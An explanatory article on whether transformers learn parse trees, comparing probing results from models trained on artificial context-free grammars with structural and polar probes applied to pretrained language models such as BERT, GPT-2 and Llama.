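# Parse structure in grammar-trained transformers compared with syntax in pretrained language models

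## What is being compared, and what would count as finding a parse tree in a network?

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a kind of neural network. Nobody writes rules of grammar into a transformer. Training adjusts its internal numbers, often billions of them, until it predicts words well, and the text it then produces is almost always grammatical. Researchers have long wondered whether such a network, in learning to predict words, also learns to work out the grammatical structure of its input. They have studied this in two ways.

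Some researchers write an artificial grammar, generate strings from it, and train a small transformer from scratch on only those strings. They know the correct structure of every string because they wrote the rules, and they have found that structure stored in the internal states of these grammar-trained models. Other researchers start with a pretrained language model, which has learned from large amounts of natural text, and search it for the structures that linguists assign to English sentences. They have found much of that structure too. Whether the two findings are the same discovery, that transformers learn to parse, depends on which structure the researchers looked for, how they scored it, and how the network uses it.

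### Two trees for one sentence

Linguists draw the structure of a sentence as a tree, and they have two ways of drawing it. A constituency tree groups words into phrases, and phrases into larger phrases. For *The keys to the cabinet are rusty* it looks like this:

```
S
├── NP
│   ├── NP
│   │   ├── Det   The
│   │   └── N     keys
│   └── PP
│       ├── P     to
│       └── NP
│           ├── Det   the
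│           └── N     cabinet
└── VP
    ├── V     are
    └── Adj   rusty
```

NP stands for noun phrase, PP for prepositional phrase, VP for verb phrase and S for the whole sentence. Jurafsky and Martin (2026) explain in *Context-Free Grammars and Constituency Parsing* that one piece of evidence for such groups is that a whole noun phrase can appear in places, such as before a verb, where most of its words could not appear alone.

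A context-free grammar (CFG) generates the tree. Each of its rules rewrites one symbol into a sequence of symbols, and for this sentence a handful is enough:

```
S  → NP VP          Det → the
NP → NP PP          N   → keys | cabinet
NP → Det N          P   → to
PP → P NP           V   → are
VP → V Adj          Adj → rusty
```

A parse tree records the steps by which a grammar's rules rewrite the start symbol S until only words are left. The symbols for phrases and word classes, called nonterminals, never appear in the finished string, so they are absent from the data when a transformer is trained on the strings.

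Even this toy grammar generates infinitely many sentences, since an NP can contain another NP. It also gives some strings more than one tree. In *the keys to the cabinet to the keys*, the last three words can modify either *the cabinet* or *the keys to the cabinet*. And it accepts *the cabinet are rusty*, because no rule makes the verb agree with the noun.

A probabilistic context-free grammar (PCFG) gives each rule a probability, and the probabilities of all the ways to expand one nonterminal sum to 1 (Singh 2020, *Statistical Constituency Parsing*). Suppose NP becomes NP PP with probability 0.3 and Det N with probability 0.7, and N becomes *keys* or *cabinet* with probability 0.5 each. Every other nonterminal has one expansion, with probability 1. The tree above uses NP → NP PP once, NP → Det N twice and each noun once, so its probability is 0.3 × 0.7² × 0.5², or about 0.037. Picking rules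 at random with these probabilities can generate any number of strings, each with a known tree.

A dependency tree has no phrases at all. It links each word directly to the word it depends on, its head:

```
rusty   (root)
├── keys        subject
│   ├── The         determiner
│   └── cabinet     modifier
│       ├── to          preposition
│       └── the         determiner
└── are         linking verb
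```

Putting *rusty* rather than *are* at the top of the tree is a convention. The Universal Dependencies guideline *cop* makes the adjective the root of such sentences and attaches the verb to it, while other schemes do the reverse. A network whose states fit a different convention from the annotators' will lose points for it, so a score below 100 may partly reflect that mismatch.

Dependency trees make some relations easier to see. Jurafsky and Martin (2026) note in *Dependency Parsing* that a verb links directly to its arguments in a dependency tree, while a constituency tree puts several nodes between them. In the example, the path from *are* to *keys* has two links and the path from *are* to *cabinet* has three, although *cabinet* is right next to *are*. Agreement between subject and verb is a popular test of syntax because the verb has to match the noun that is closer in the tree. Having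 two kinds of tree complicates the comparison between the two kinds of model, because an artificial CFG comes with constituency trees, while much of the work on pretrained models scores dependency trees. Rules that pick out the head word of each phrase can turn a constituency tree into a dependency tree, but the conversion loses the phrase names and some of the nesting.

### Scoring a predicted tree

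Researchers score a tree by comparing it with a reference tree. For English, the reference usually comes from the Penn Treebank, a collection of sentences with hand-annotated constituency trees.

Phrases are usually scored with F1, which measures the overlap between the word spans that form phrases in the predicted tree and those in the reference tree. Precision is the share of predicted spans that are correct, recall is the share of reference spans that were predicted, and F1 combines them as 2PR/(P + R). Labelled F1 counts a span as correct only if its phrase name also matches. Unlabelled F1 ignores names, so it suits methods that group words into phrases without labelling them.

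Suppose a method returns [[The keys] [[to the cabinet] [are rusty]]]. Leaving out single words, this tree has five spans: the full sentence, *The keys*, *to the cabinet are rusty*, *to the cabinet* and *are rusty*. Four of these are among the six spans in the reference tree, so precision is 4/5, recall is 4/6, and F1 is 8/11, or 72.7 out of 100. The score also depends on the counting rules. Every method gets the full-sentence span right, and leaving it out lowers this prediction's F1 to 66.7. With that span counted, a baseline that nests every word to the right, [The [keys [to [the [cabinet [are rusty]]]]]], gets two of six spans right and scores 33.3 without using any information about the sentence's structure.

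A common score for dependency trees is the undirected unlabelled attachment score (UUAS), the percentage of reference links that the prediction recovers, ignoring their direction and grammatical label. The sentence about the keys has six links. A method that links each word to the next gets three of them right (*The–keys*, *the–cabinet*, *are–rusty*), so it scores 50.

### States, heads and the direction of prediction

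A transformer represents text as numbers, so it has no parse tree that we can look at directly. The model first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, usually between 10 and 100 in the models that *Language Model Behavior* (Chang and Bergen, 2023) surveyed. Each layer gives every token a new vector, called the token's hidden state at that layer. The vector for *keys* starts with no information from the rest of the sentence and gains some further up the stack.

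That information arrives through attention heads, several to a layer. For each token, a head computes a query vector q, a key vector k and a value vector v. It compares the query of token i with the key of every available token j and converts the results into attention weights, positive numbers that sum to 1:

```
weight(i, j) = softmax over j of ( q_i · k_j / √d )
output(i)    = sum over j of weight(i, j) × v_j
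```

Here d is the length of the key vectors, and softmax is the function that produces the weights. If a head at *are* puts a weight of 0.8 on *keys*, most of what it adds to the state of *are* comes from the value vector of *keys*. The weights are computed from the queries and keys, and are then used to combine the values. Training determines what each head does. *Language Models as Models of Language* (Millière, 2024) reports that GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, has 9,216 heads.

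Pretrained models also differ in what they learn to predict. A masked model such as Google's BERT gets a sentence with gaps, such as *The keys to the cabinet ___ rusty*, and fills them using the words on both sides. An autoregressive model such as EleutherAI's Pythia or Meta's Llama gets *The keys to the cabinet* and predicts the next token, and its attention heads can put weight only on the current token and earlier ones. This limits where a tree could be represented. In an autoregressive model, the state at *keys* cannot reflect the phrase *to the cabinet*, which comes later. The state at *cabinet* is the first that could register the end of the long noun phrase, but that end is still uncertain because the sentence might continue with *in the hall*.

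### Probes, and what to hold them against

Researchers train a probe to find out what the hidden states contain. A probe is a small model that predicts a linguistic property, such as each word's part of speech, from the hidden states. They keep the network fixed while training the probe. If the probe does well on sentences it was not trained on, the states seem to contain information about that property.

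The probe is also trained, so a high score might reflect what the probe learned rather than what the network represents. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, point out that if the states preserve the full sentence, an expressive enough probe with enough data can learn any task from them, including parsing. A high score therefore means little without a baseline to compare it with.

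One remedy is to run the same probe on inputs that should not contain a tree. Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, did this with a probe that looks for a linear map under which distances between word vectors match distances in the dependency tree. On Penn Treebank sentences, joining each word to its neighbour scored a UUAS of 48.9. Word vectors without any context scored 26.8, and passing them through a layer of random, untrained weights raised the score to 59.8. The best layer of the larger BERT model scored 82.5, which leaves a gap of about 23 points to explain. This figure is rough because the untrained layer came from a recurrent network, which processes words one after another, rather than from an untrained BERT.

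The control task of Hewitt and Liang takes another route and measures how much the probe can simply memorise. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random part-of-speech label, the same one wherever the word occurs: *keys* might always count as an adverb. Nothing in the language predicts such labels, so a probe can get them right only by memorising them word by word. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on this one. They tested probes on ELMo, a pretrained recurrent network:

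| Probe and task | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, part of speech | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, part of speech | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Bilinear, dependency links | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| One hidden layer, dependency links | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |

The two part-of-speech probes are equally accurate on the real task, but the control shows that the probe with a hidden layer could have got most of its score by memorising. For dependency links, the control attaches each word to itself, to the first word or to the last, and a probe with a hidden layer did slightly better on this arbitrary rule than on English grammar. The choice of measure can also reverse a ranking of layers. ELMo's first layer had higher part-of-speech accuracy than its second (97.2 to 96.6) but lower selectivity (26.0 to 31.4).

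Control tasks need care when applied to grammar-trained models. If an artificial language has only a few symbols, any probe can memorise a random label for each, so selectivity is uninformative. The control has to rule out whatever shortcut the probe could use in that setting. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) assigned its random labels by position because the position of a state was the likely shortcut.

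### Four claims

"The network has learned the parse tree" can mean at least four things, and each takes more evidence than the one before:

1. The tree can be decoded from the hidden states.
2. Attention follows the tree, so that heads put their largest weights on pairs of words or phrases that the tree connects.
3. The model's output depends on the decoded structure. Change the structure in the states, and the predictions change to match.
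4. Two models compute the structure by the same mechanism.

A parse tree can be decoded from a network's states even when no attention head follows the tree's links. ELMo's recurrent layers have no attention heads, yet Hewitt and Manning recovered 77.0 per cent of the dependency links from its states. Something similar could happen in a transformer if its heads spread their weight evenly over the earlier words and later computation separated the combined information.

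Attention can follow the tree without affecting the output. If a head at *are* puts nearly all its weight on *keys* but its value vectors are all zero, deleting the head changes no prediction. In a less extreme case, a model might have a head that finds the subject but still make its verbs agree with the nearest noun, which is good enough for most sentences. Probes can likewise detect information that has little effect on the output. Millière describes experiments by Elazar and colleagues, who erased linguistic information from a model's states and found that high decoding accuracy did not always go with a large effect on its predictions. Even a perfectly selective probe shows only that the information is there, not that the model uses it.

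Philosophers disagree about how much of this a state must satisfy before it *represents* a tree. Millière requires that the state carry information about the feature, that the system use that information for its task, and that the state be able to misrepresent the feature. *Representation in large language models* (2025) rejects the third condition as a test for representation. Whether or not representation requires it, that condition suggests a good experiment. If researchers edit the states so that *are* seems to belong with *cabinet*, and the model then prefers *is*, the output depends on the structure in the way a parse would predict. If the edit only makes the model's predictions worse in general, that is much weaker evidence, because nearly any rough edit does so.

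Finally, two systems can depend on the same tree but compute it differently, as textbook parsers do. The CKY algorithm uses dynamic programming to fill a table with every phrase it can find over short spans, then combines those entries into phrases over longer spans. A shift-reduce parser moves through the sentence once, pushing words onto a stack and merging the top items when a rule fits. With the toy grammar above, both return the same tree for *The keys to the cabinet are rusty*. If we add a rule that picks the verb by looking at the tree, both will pick the same verb, and altering the tree will cause the same errors in both.

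Their intermediate steps differ, though. The table also gets an entry that marks *the cabinet are rusty* as a sentence, because the toy grammar allows it. If a shift-reduce parser merges whenever it can, it never builds that sentence, because it has already merged *the cabinet* into the longer noun phrase before it reaches *are*. A researcher could only tell the two apart by looking for the phrases that each one builds and then discards, because the finished tree contains none of them.

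## What does a transformer trained on an artificial grammar learn about the parse?

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained transformers with about 86 million parameters on strings from grammars they designed to be hard to parse. They then looked for the parse trees in the trained networks, using probes on the hidden states and averages over the attention weights, and concluded that the networks largely mimic dynamic-programming parsing. They have very good evidence that a linear probe can decode the tree, but weaker evidence about the algorithm, in large part because of one of the models they trained for comparison.

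### Grammars that are hard to parse

Their main family of grammars, cfg3, has seven levels. The start symbol is at level 1, nonterminals fill levels 2 to 6, and the terminal symbols, the only ones the transformer sees, make up level 7. Each rule rewrites a symbol into two or three symbols from the next level, and all the rules for a symbol are equally likely. A string therefore has between 2⁶ = 64 and 3⁶ = 729 tokens.

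The five hard versions have only three symbols at every level below the start symbol. In the hardest one, cfg3f, each nonterminal has three or four rules, the median string has 247 tokens, and there are probably more than 10⁸⁰ possible strings. Every training string was freshly sampled, for a total of 4.9 billion tokens, so memorising strings would not have helped the models much. Having so few symbols makes parsing harder because each one appears in many different phrases. English word classes provide much more information about the parse, and even a tiny transformer learns a grammar extracted from the Penn Treebank.

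A fragment of cfg3f shows the difficulty. Its terminal symbols are 1, 2 and 3, and its nonterminals have numbers from 7 up, written with an N in front to keep the two apart. These are some of its rules:

```
N13 → N11 N12        N8 → 1 2  |  3 1 1  |  3 3 1
N11 → N8 N8          N9 → 3 3
N12 → N9 N8          N7 → 2 2 1
```

Starting from N13, a level-4 symbol, they can produce this tree:

```
N13
├── N11
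│   ├── N8    1 2
│   └── N8    3 1 1
└── N12
    ├── N9    3 3
    └── N8    1 2
```

The ancestors of a token are the nonterminals above it in the tree. A phrase boundary, which Allen-Zhu and Li call an NT-end, is the last token of a phrase. For the nine tokens in the example, with an asterisk at each boundary:

```
position            1     2     3     4     5     6     7     8     9
token               1     2     3     1     1     3     3     1     2
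level-6 ancestor    N8    N8*   N8    N8    N8*   N9    N9*   N8    N8*
level-5 ancestor    N11   N11   N11   N11   N11*  N12   N12   N12   N12*
level-4 ancestor    N13   N13   N13   N13   N13   N13   N13   N13   N13*
```

The tokens at positions 6 to 8, 3 3 1, are also a valid N8. A parser that merged them would leave a 2 at position 9, which could start an N7. That analysis fails here because N13 ends at position 9. In another string the same tokens might well split that way, and at position 8 a model reading from left to right does not yet have the tokens needed to distinguish the two cases. Allen-Zhu and Li call this local ambiguity. A complete cfg3 string nearly always has a single tree, though, so a probe has a definite right answer. They also trained models on grammars whose complete strings often have several trees, but did not probe those models because there is often no single right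 answer.

### Decoding the tree from the hidden states

The probe has to name every token's ancestor at every level. The state at that token is often not enough, since the first token of a phrase arrives before the tokens that settle what kind of phrase it is. Allen-Zhu and Li therefore let the probe use the last-layer states from the whole string. For position i in string x it computes

```
G_i(x)      =  sum over r and k of  w(r, i, k) × f_r( E_k(x) )
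w(r, i, k)  =  softmax over k of  ( P(i, r) · P(k, r) )
```

Here E_k(x) is the last-layer state at position k. Each of the 16 linear maps f_r turns a state into one score per nonterminal. The probe learns these maps along with the P vectors, which belong to positions.

The probe's weights w depend only on the positions i and k. They are constant once training ends, so the probe's weighted sum of linear maps is itself linear in the hidden states. Attention weights look similar, but a transformer computes them from the hidden states, so the output of an attention head is not linear in those states. The probe can add up evidence from many positions, but how it uses one state cannot depend on the value of another.

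For cfg3f, the probe named the right ancestor for this percentage of tokens:

| Model | Level 6 | Level 5 | Level 4 | Level 3 | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT, absolute positions | 100 | 97.6 | 94.3 | 88.4 | 85.9 |
| GPT, relative positions | 100 | 97.5 | 94.8 | 92.9 | 93.5 |
| GPT, rotary positions | 100 | 97.7 | 95.2 | 93.3 | 94.2 |
| GPT, attention from position alone | 100 | 97.9 | 95.6 | 93.5 | 93.9 |
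| GPT, fixed uniform attention | 100 | 98.2 | 95.8 | 93.2 | 93.5 |
| DeBERTa | 100 | 99.6 | 96.3 | 84.0 | 77.5 |
| Untrained transformer | 71.3 | 49.9 | 44.6 | 59.1 | 68.6 |

Level 6 has the smallest phrases and level 2 the largest. The GPT models are all autoregressive and differ in how they handle position. The first row shows the original GPT-2 design, which gives every position its own vector, while the relative and rotary versions use the distance between tokens. In the two rows after those, the attention weights do not depend on the tokens.

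The untrained transformer, which has random weights, is the baseline. Its score at level 2 is high, at 68.6, but the answer there is often easy to guess. Three of the four rules for the start symbol begin with N20, so a probe that always predicts N20 for the opening tokens will be right in three strings out of four. The gap is much wider in the middle of the tree. At level 4 the untrained network scores 44.6 and the model with relative positions scores 94.8, and the probe is unlikely to explain a difference of 50 points.

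Allen-Zhu and Li trained DeBERTa, a later variant of BERT, from scratch on the same strings to fill in masked tokens. It does slightly better than the GPT models at levels 5 and 4, then drops to 77.5 at level 2, only nine points above the untrained network. Their explanation is that a masked model can fill most gaps from the nearest 20 or so tokens and rarely needs the largest phrases. If so, the training task strongly affects what a model learns about the parse, and results for GPT-style models may not hold for BERT-style ones.

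Allen-Zhu and Li next tested where the information is stored by restricting the probe to the state at position i, or to that state and its two neighbours. At phrase boundaries, the restricted probe could still predict the ancestors of the phrases ending there almost perfectly. In the example, the state at position 5 would contain N8 and N11, and the state at position 9 would contain N8, N12 and N13. Position 9 is also the first position where an autoregressive model could have this information, so the finding is consistent with the model working out each phrase as soon as it is complete. DeBERTa did not store the larger phrases at their boundaries.

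A probe can only use such a state if it has information about where the phrase ends, and Allen-Zhu and Li found that boundaries are decodable too. At level 2, however, the whole-string probe scored 99.8% on the relative-position model and 99.4% even on the untrained one. Both scores are high because hardly any tokens end such a large phrase, so "no boundary" is nearly always right. Level 5 is a better test, with scores of 98.8% and 85.6%, respectively.

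The tree appears from the bottom up during training. After 2,500 of the 100,000 training steps, the probe found level-6 ancestors in the original GPT-2 design with 99.5 per cent accuracy. Its level-2 accuracy was 68.7 per cent, about the same as for the untrained network.

In another experiment, Allen-Zhu and Li replaced each terminal symbol with a random choice from a set of tokens, much as a noun slot can hold many different nouns. The models saw only the tokens, drawn from a vocabulary of 90 or 300. They learned similar embedding vectors for tokens from the same set, so something like a part of speech was present before the first layer of attention.

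### Attention between phrase boundaries

Many attention heads mostly attend to tokens at some preferred distance. Such a head will put a lot of weight on nearby phrase boundaries even if it has nothing to do with phrases. Allen-Zhu and Li corrected for this by subtracting the average weight at each distance:

```
B(j → i)  =  A(j → i)  −  average of A over all pairs the same distance apart
```

A(j → i) is the weight that a head at position j puts on the earlier position i. If a head puts an average weight of 0.05 on the token four places back, but puts 0.20 on position 5 when it is at position 9 of the example, then B, the part of the weight that distance does not account for, is 0.15.

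After this correction, attention towards phrase boundaries was still higher than expected, and the excess fell quickly for tokens just before or after a boundary. The excess was largest between tokens that both ended a phrase, especially when the phrases were adjacent. In the example, position 9 would put more extra weight on position 5, where N11 ends, than on the end of a phrase further back. Heads that do this are called boundary-linking heads. Different layers and heads specialised in different levels of the grammar, and the pattern appeared in several of the cfg3 grammars.

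Subtracting the average for each distance may not remove every irrelevant effect. Of the ten rules for N7, N8 and N9, only N9 → 3 3 ends in a 3, so a head that gave more weight to 1s and 2s regardless of the parse would also give extra weight to phrase boundaries. Such a bias would less easily explain extra weight on the *adjacent* phrase, so the adjacency result is the most convincing of the three.

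### From attention links to dynamic programming

Write DP(i, j, a) for an entry in a dynamic-programming parser's table which states that the tokens after position i, up to and including j, can form a phrase of type a. The parser combines entries by one principle:

```
DP(k, i, b)  and  DP(i, j, c)  and a rule a → b c    give    DP(k, j, a)
```

In the example, take k = 0, i = 5 and j = 9. Allen-Zhu and Li's argument then goes like this:

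1. The state at position 5 contains N11, covering tokens 1 to 5. That is DP(0, 5, N11).
2. The state at position 9 contains N12, covering tokens 6 to 9. That is DP(5, 9, N12).
3. The rule N13 → N11 N12 now gives DP(0, 9, N13). Position 5 comes too early to store this result, and the probes do find N13 at position 9.
4. To apply the rule, the network needs both N11 and N12 at position 9. It has N12 there already, but N11 is at position 5, and only attention moves information between positions. So position 9 has to attend to position 5.

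The last step predicts attention from one phrase boundary to the adjacent boundary at the same level, which is what the corrected weights show.

Predicting the next token requires a second table. Let DP₂(j, a) mean that a phrase of type a may come next after the first j tokens. If DP₂(i, b) holds, the tokens from i + 1 to j form a c, and there is a rule b → c a, then DP₂(j, a) holds. In the example, an N9 ends at position 7. If an N12 was allowed after position 5, the rule N12 → N9 N8 means that an N8 may come next. The network again needs information from an earlier boundary, but the two boundaries now end phrases at different levels (N9 at position 7 and N11 at position 5). Allen-Zhu and Li also found extra attention between such pairs.

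To match the grammar's probabilities, the network would have to replace these yes-or-no entries with numbers. The standard method is the inside-outside algorithm. Its inside pass works upwards and computes the probability of the tokens in a span, given that they form a certain phrase. Its outside pass then works downwards and computes the corresponding probability for the tokens around the span.

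### Other algorithms that fit the same evidence

In the example, a table-filling parser would also make the entry DP(5, 8, N8), for the tokens 3 3 1, but would not use it later. Allen-Zhu and Li probed only for phrases in the correct tree, which they call the backbone of the table. A shift-reduce parser that made all the right merges would build the same backbone. It would also combine N11 with N12 at position 9, and would need the same link to position 5. A probe for the unused N8 at position 8 would have better distinguished the two kinds of parser.

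Even if the network does use dynamic programming, it could be running any of many programs. Allen-Zhu and Li point out that the number of orders in which a program could fill the table grows exponentially with the length of the string, and say that identifying the one a network uses is nearly impossible. *Context-Free Recognition with Transformers* (2026) accepts their reading and adds a quite different program, which combines spans in parallel so that the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the string's length. A hypothesis that covers all these programs is hard to refute with probes and attention averages.

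The models' behaviour on ungrammatical input suggests that they do something looser than exact parsing. Allen-Zhu and Li replaced about 15 per cent of the tokens in a prefix at random. An exact parser would usually find no valid parse of the result, and so could not predict what comes next. Models trained on clean strings still produced a completion that fitted the original prefix about 30 per cent of the time. When the training data also contained corrupted strings, this rose to between 60 and 82 per cent, depending on the type of corruption. The models may compute an approximate parse, or they may often need only the last few tokens, and these figures do not show which.

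All of this evidence is correlational. Allen-Zhu and Li did not remove the boundary-linking heads from a trained model to see whether its predictions got worse, or swap a stored N11 for an N10 to see whether the next tokens changed to match.

### A decodable tree without boundary-linking heads

One of the trained models cannot have boundary-linking heads because its attention is fixed and uniform. Each layer has eight heads, which average over the previous 1, 3, 7, 15, 31, 63, 127 and 255 tokens respectively. A token's weight depends only on how far back it is, so B is zero except for small effects near the start of a string. Yet the probe decodes the tree from this model as well as from the one with relative positions. Accuracy is 93.5 per cent for both at level 2, and 95.8 against 94.8 per cent at level 4.

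The uniform-attention model also predicts well. Allen-Zhu and Li used KL divergence, which is zero for a perfect match, to compare each model's next-token probabilities with the true ones. On cfg3f, the uniform-attention model scored 0.00112. The relative-position model did better, at 0.00043, and the original GPT-2 design did worse, at 0.00455. In the journal version, Allen-Zhu and Li (2025) call uniform attention "surprisingly effective" and say that it led to their later design, Canon layers.

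So a network can end up with a decodable parse tree without boundary-linking heads. In the example, an average over the previous seven tokens carries the contents of position 5 to position 9, mixed with those of neighbouring positions. The rest of the layer, a small feedforward network that processes each position separately, then has to extract the relevant information. Boundary-linking heads may still help a network that has them, which would fit with the relative-position model's better predictions. But the two models also differ in width and number of heads, and Allen-Zhu and Li trained each only once.

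The result does not rule out dynamic programming either. In *An expressivity analysis of hierarchical modelling in deep transformers via bounded-depth grammars*, Nandakumar, Qu and colleagues (2026) prove that a transformer whose attention depends only on position can carry out bottom-up dynamic programming for grammars of fixed depth. The proof assumes that all the rules for any one nonterminal have the same length, which is not true of cfg3f. The uniform-attention model does, however, undermine the inference from a decodable tree to a particular pattern of attention.

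Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, found the same problem in a much simpler language. Its strings consist of brackets that must close in the right order, so `[()]` is valid and `([)]` is not. The obvious way to predict a closing bracket is to attend to the last unmatched opening bracket. They trained two-layer transformers with one head per layer on two types of bracket, nested up to four deep. All the models predicted the closing bracket with at least 97 per cent accuracy, but most did not show this attention pattern.

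The attention patterns also varied between training runs. Wen and colleagues trained each design from 40 random starting points and measured the squared distance between the resulting patterns on the same input. The average distance was 2.20 for models with position information and 2.27 for models without it, compared with 2.85 for patterns drawn at random. Two successful models therefore differed nearly as much as two random patterns.

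Wen and colleagues also proved that uniform attention is enough to track nesting, and the models they trained with it were more than 99 per cent accurate. If the first layer has worked out the type and depth of every bracket, then in the second layer each opening bracket can contribute some vector v and the bracket that closes it −v, so that every completed pair cancels out of the average. After `([]`, only the contribution of the round bracket is left, so the next closing bracket has to be a round one. The network keeps track of the nesting, but its attention weights show no trace of it.

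This makes it risky to identify an algorithm from attention patterns, especially with only one training run per model. But I would not assume the result fully applies to Allen-Zhu and Li's models.

The boundary pattern appeared in several grammars, and an average over many heads in a twelve-layer network may well vary less than the pattern of a single head. The amount of variation also depends on the design. When Wen and colleagues fixed the first layer's output in advance, the average distance fell to 0.24.

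### Watching the parse develop during training

*Stagewise and Interpretable Emergence of Inside—Outside Computation in Transformer-based Language Models* (Parley, 2026) gives the dynamic-programming reading some more recent support of a different kind. Parley describes Allen-Zhu and Li's analysis as "post-mortem" because it deals mainly with finished models, and instead follows the learning process. Parley's grammars have three levels of rules, with eight symbols at each level and rules of length two or three. The transformer has to predict the last token of a string from all the tokens before it.

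The rules are random, which makes it possible to calculate the loss (prediction error) of an ideal predictor that uses only the lowest level of rules, the lowest two, or all three. During training, the transformer's loss settled near these values one after another. At each stage, a linear probe at the relevant phrase boundary could decode the nonterminal that the model needed to reach that loss.

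Parley also compared two training sets drawn from the same grammar. In one, every rule had length three, so all the trees had the same shape and phrase boundaries were predictable. A three-layer transformer learned this set with one layer per level of the grammar. *A theory of platonic representations in language models* (2026) cites Zhou and colleagues, who likewise showed that an upward pass through the tree is sufficient when its shape never changes, and that trained transformers can find this solution.

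In the other training set the shape varied, so the model had to infer where the phrases were. Three layers did not reach the ideal loss even after about ten million training steps, but six did. In networks with six and twelve layers, the highest nonterminal that Parley probed for became decodable around the middle layers, and the prediction of the last token kept improving through the second half of the network. Parley interprets the first half as the inside pass and the second half as the outside pass.

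The comparison is useful because the rules are the same in both cases, yet the network is organised differently when it has to find the tree's shape. We would expect this if it had learned something like the inside-outside algorithm. But any method that computes the right probabilities would reach the same loss values, and the evidence for the division into two halves again comes from probes. Parley did not test whether altering the nonterminals decoded in the middle layers changes the predicted token.

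## What do probes find in models trained on natural text?

Nobody has a complete grammar of English to check a network against, so researchers who probe pretrained language models rely on hand-annotated sentences. Much of this work goes back to 2019, when Hewitt and Manning's structural probe did far better on BERT-large (340 million parameters) than on their baselines. Researchers have since applied the same probe to models with up to 27 billion parameters and have learned much more about the mistakes it makes.

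### Distances that encode a tree

If you know how many links separate every two words of a sentence, you can draw its dependency tree, because the words that are one link apart are exactly the ones to join. Hewitt and Manning looked for these distances in the hidden states. A state contains a lot besides syntax, so their probe first multiplies it by a matrix B, which can discard whatever is irrelevant. The distance between words i and j is then

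```
d(i, j)  =  ‖ B(h_i − h_j) ‖²
```

where h_i is the state of word i and ‖v‖² is the sum of the squares of the numbers in v. Training chooses the B that brings these distances as close as possible to the number of links in the annotated trees:

```
minimise   sum over sentences of   1/n² × sum over i and j of  | links(i, j) − d(i, j) |
```

Here n is the number of words in the sentence, and dividing by n² stops long sentences from dominating.

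Take the sentence *Keys are rusty*. In Universal Dependencies, both *keys* and *are* attach to *rusty*. Suppose each state has only three numbers, and that B keeps the first two and drops the third:

```
word       state h        B h
keys      (1, 0, 5)      (1, 0)
are       (0, 1, 4)      (0, 1)
rusty     (0, 0, 1)      (0, 0)

pair            links in tree    squared distance before B    after B
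keys – rusty          1                     17                   1
are – rusty           1                     10                   1
keys – are            2                      3                   2
```

The probe's tree is the minimum spanning tree, which connects all the words with the smallest total distance. One way to find it is to go through the pairs from closest to furthest, linking each pair unless the two words are already connected. After B, this correctly links *keys* and *are* to *rusty*. With the distances before B, it would link each word to its neighbour, *keys* to *are* and *are* to *rusty*.

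The example also shows why the distance is squared. The straight-line distance between (1, 0) and (0, 1) is about 1.41, but its square is 2, the number of links between *keys* and *are*.

A real probe never fits the distances exactly, but it can still recover the correct tree. For example, if the three distances came out as 1.2, 0.9 and 1.6, the sentence would add about 0.16 to the training loss, but the spanning tree would be the same.

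The links in this tree have no direction, so Hewitt and Manning trained a second matrix to supply it. When a word's vector is transformed by this matrix, its squared length approximates the word's depth, which is the number of links between the word and the root. Of two linked words, the deeper one depends on the other. *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, the blog post that accompanied their paper, explains that such a result strictly shows whether the model encodes syntax in a form that this probe can extract, which is a narrower question than whether the model has learned syntax.

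### The same probe on other models

The probe worked best on layer 16 of BERT-large's 24. Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues (2026), in *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance*, trained structural probes throughout five other models, again on the Penn Treebank. These are the best scores:

| Model | Context for each word | Best layer | UUAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | both sides | 8 of 12 | 81.5 |
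| DeBERTa-v3-base | both sides | 9 of 12 | 78.8 |
| ModernBERT-base | both sides | 15 of 22 | 76.2 |
| GPT-2 | earlier words only | 8 of 12 | 77.6 |
| GPT-J | earlier words only | 8 of 28 | 78.3 |

GPT-J has 6 billion parameters, over 50 times as many as BERT-base, but its score is three points lower. Part of the reason may be that an autoregressive model computes each word's state without access to the words that follow. A better language model does not necessarily give the probe a better tree. Chen and Chin (2026), in *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies*, trained probes on 13 autoregressive models with between 1 and 27 billion parameters, and each model's best layer scored between 56 and 67. Those scores are not comparable with the ones in the table because they were measured on web text, from the English Web Treebank.

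### Adding the direction and type of each relation

The structural probe's distances cannot distinguish *the dog followed the child* from *the child followed the dog*. The verb is one link from each noun in both sentences, and nothing marks which noun is the subject. Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2024), in *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models*, proposed that the missing information is in the direction from one word's vector to the other's. Their Polar Probe is still a single matrix B, but its training loss has a second part:

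```
loss  =  distance loss  +  10 × average of ( cos(Bs, Bs′) − same(s, s′) )²
```

Here s and s′ are each the difference between the states of two linked words, and same(s, s′) is 1 if the two links have the same type and 0 otherwise. The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular, so training lines up all the subject links and makes them perpendicular to, for example, the object links. In the example, the subject link, *keys* minus *rusty*, is (1, 0) after B, and the linking-verb link, *are* minus *rusty*, is (0, 1), so the two are already perpendicular.

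To classify a new link, the probe compares the link's vector with the average vector for each type and picks the type with the largest absolute cosine. The sign of that cosine shows which word is the head.

Diego-Simón and colleagues tested this on layer 16 of BERT-large, Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, using the English Web Treebank. One of their measures was AUC, which here is the chance that two links of the same type have a higher cosine similarity than two links of different types. Guessing gives 50 per cent. The Polar Probe reached 95 per cent and the structural probe 74, while the raw states with no probe gave 80. A Polar Probe trained on a network with random weights stayed at 50, so the probe cannot create the pattern from arbitrary states.

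The 80 per cent for raw states is surprisingly high. Diego-Simón and colleagues suggest that this is because words of the same class have similar states, and word class is a strong clue to the relation. For example, a link between *the* and a noun is nearly always a determiner link. Some of what the Polar Probe reads may therefore be word class rather than the relation itself.

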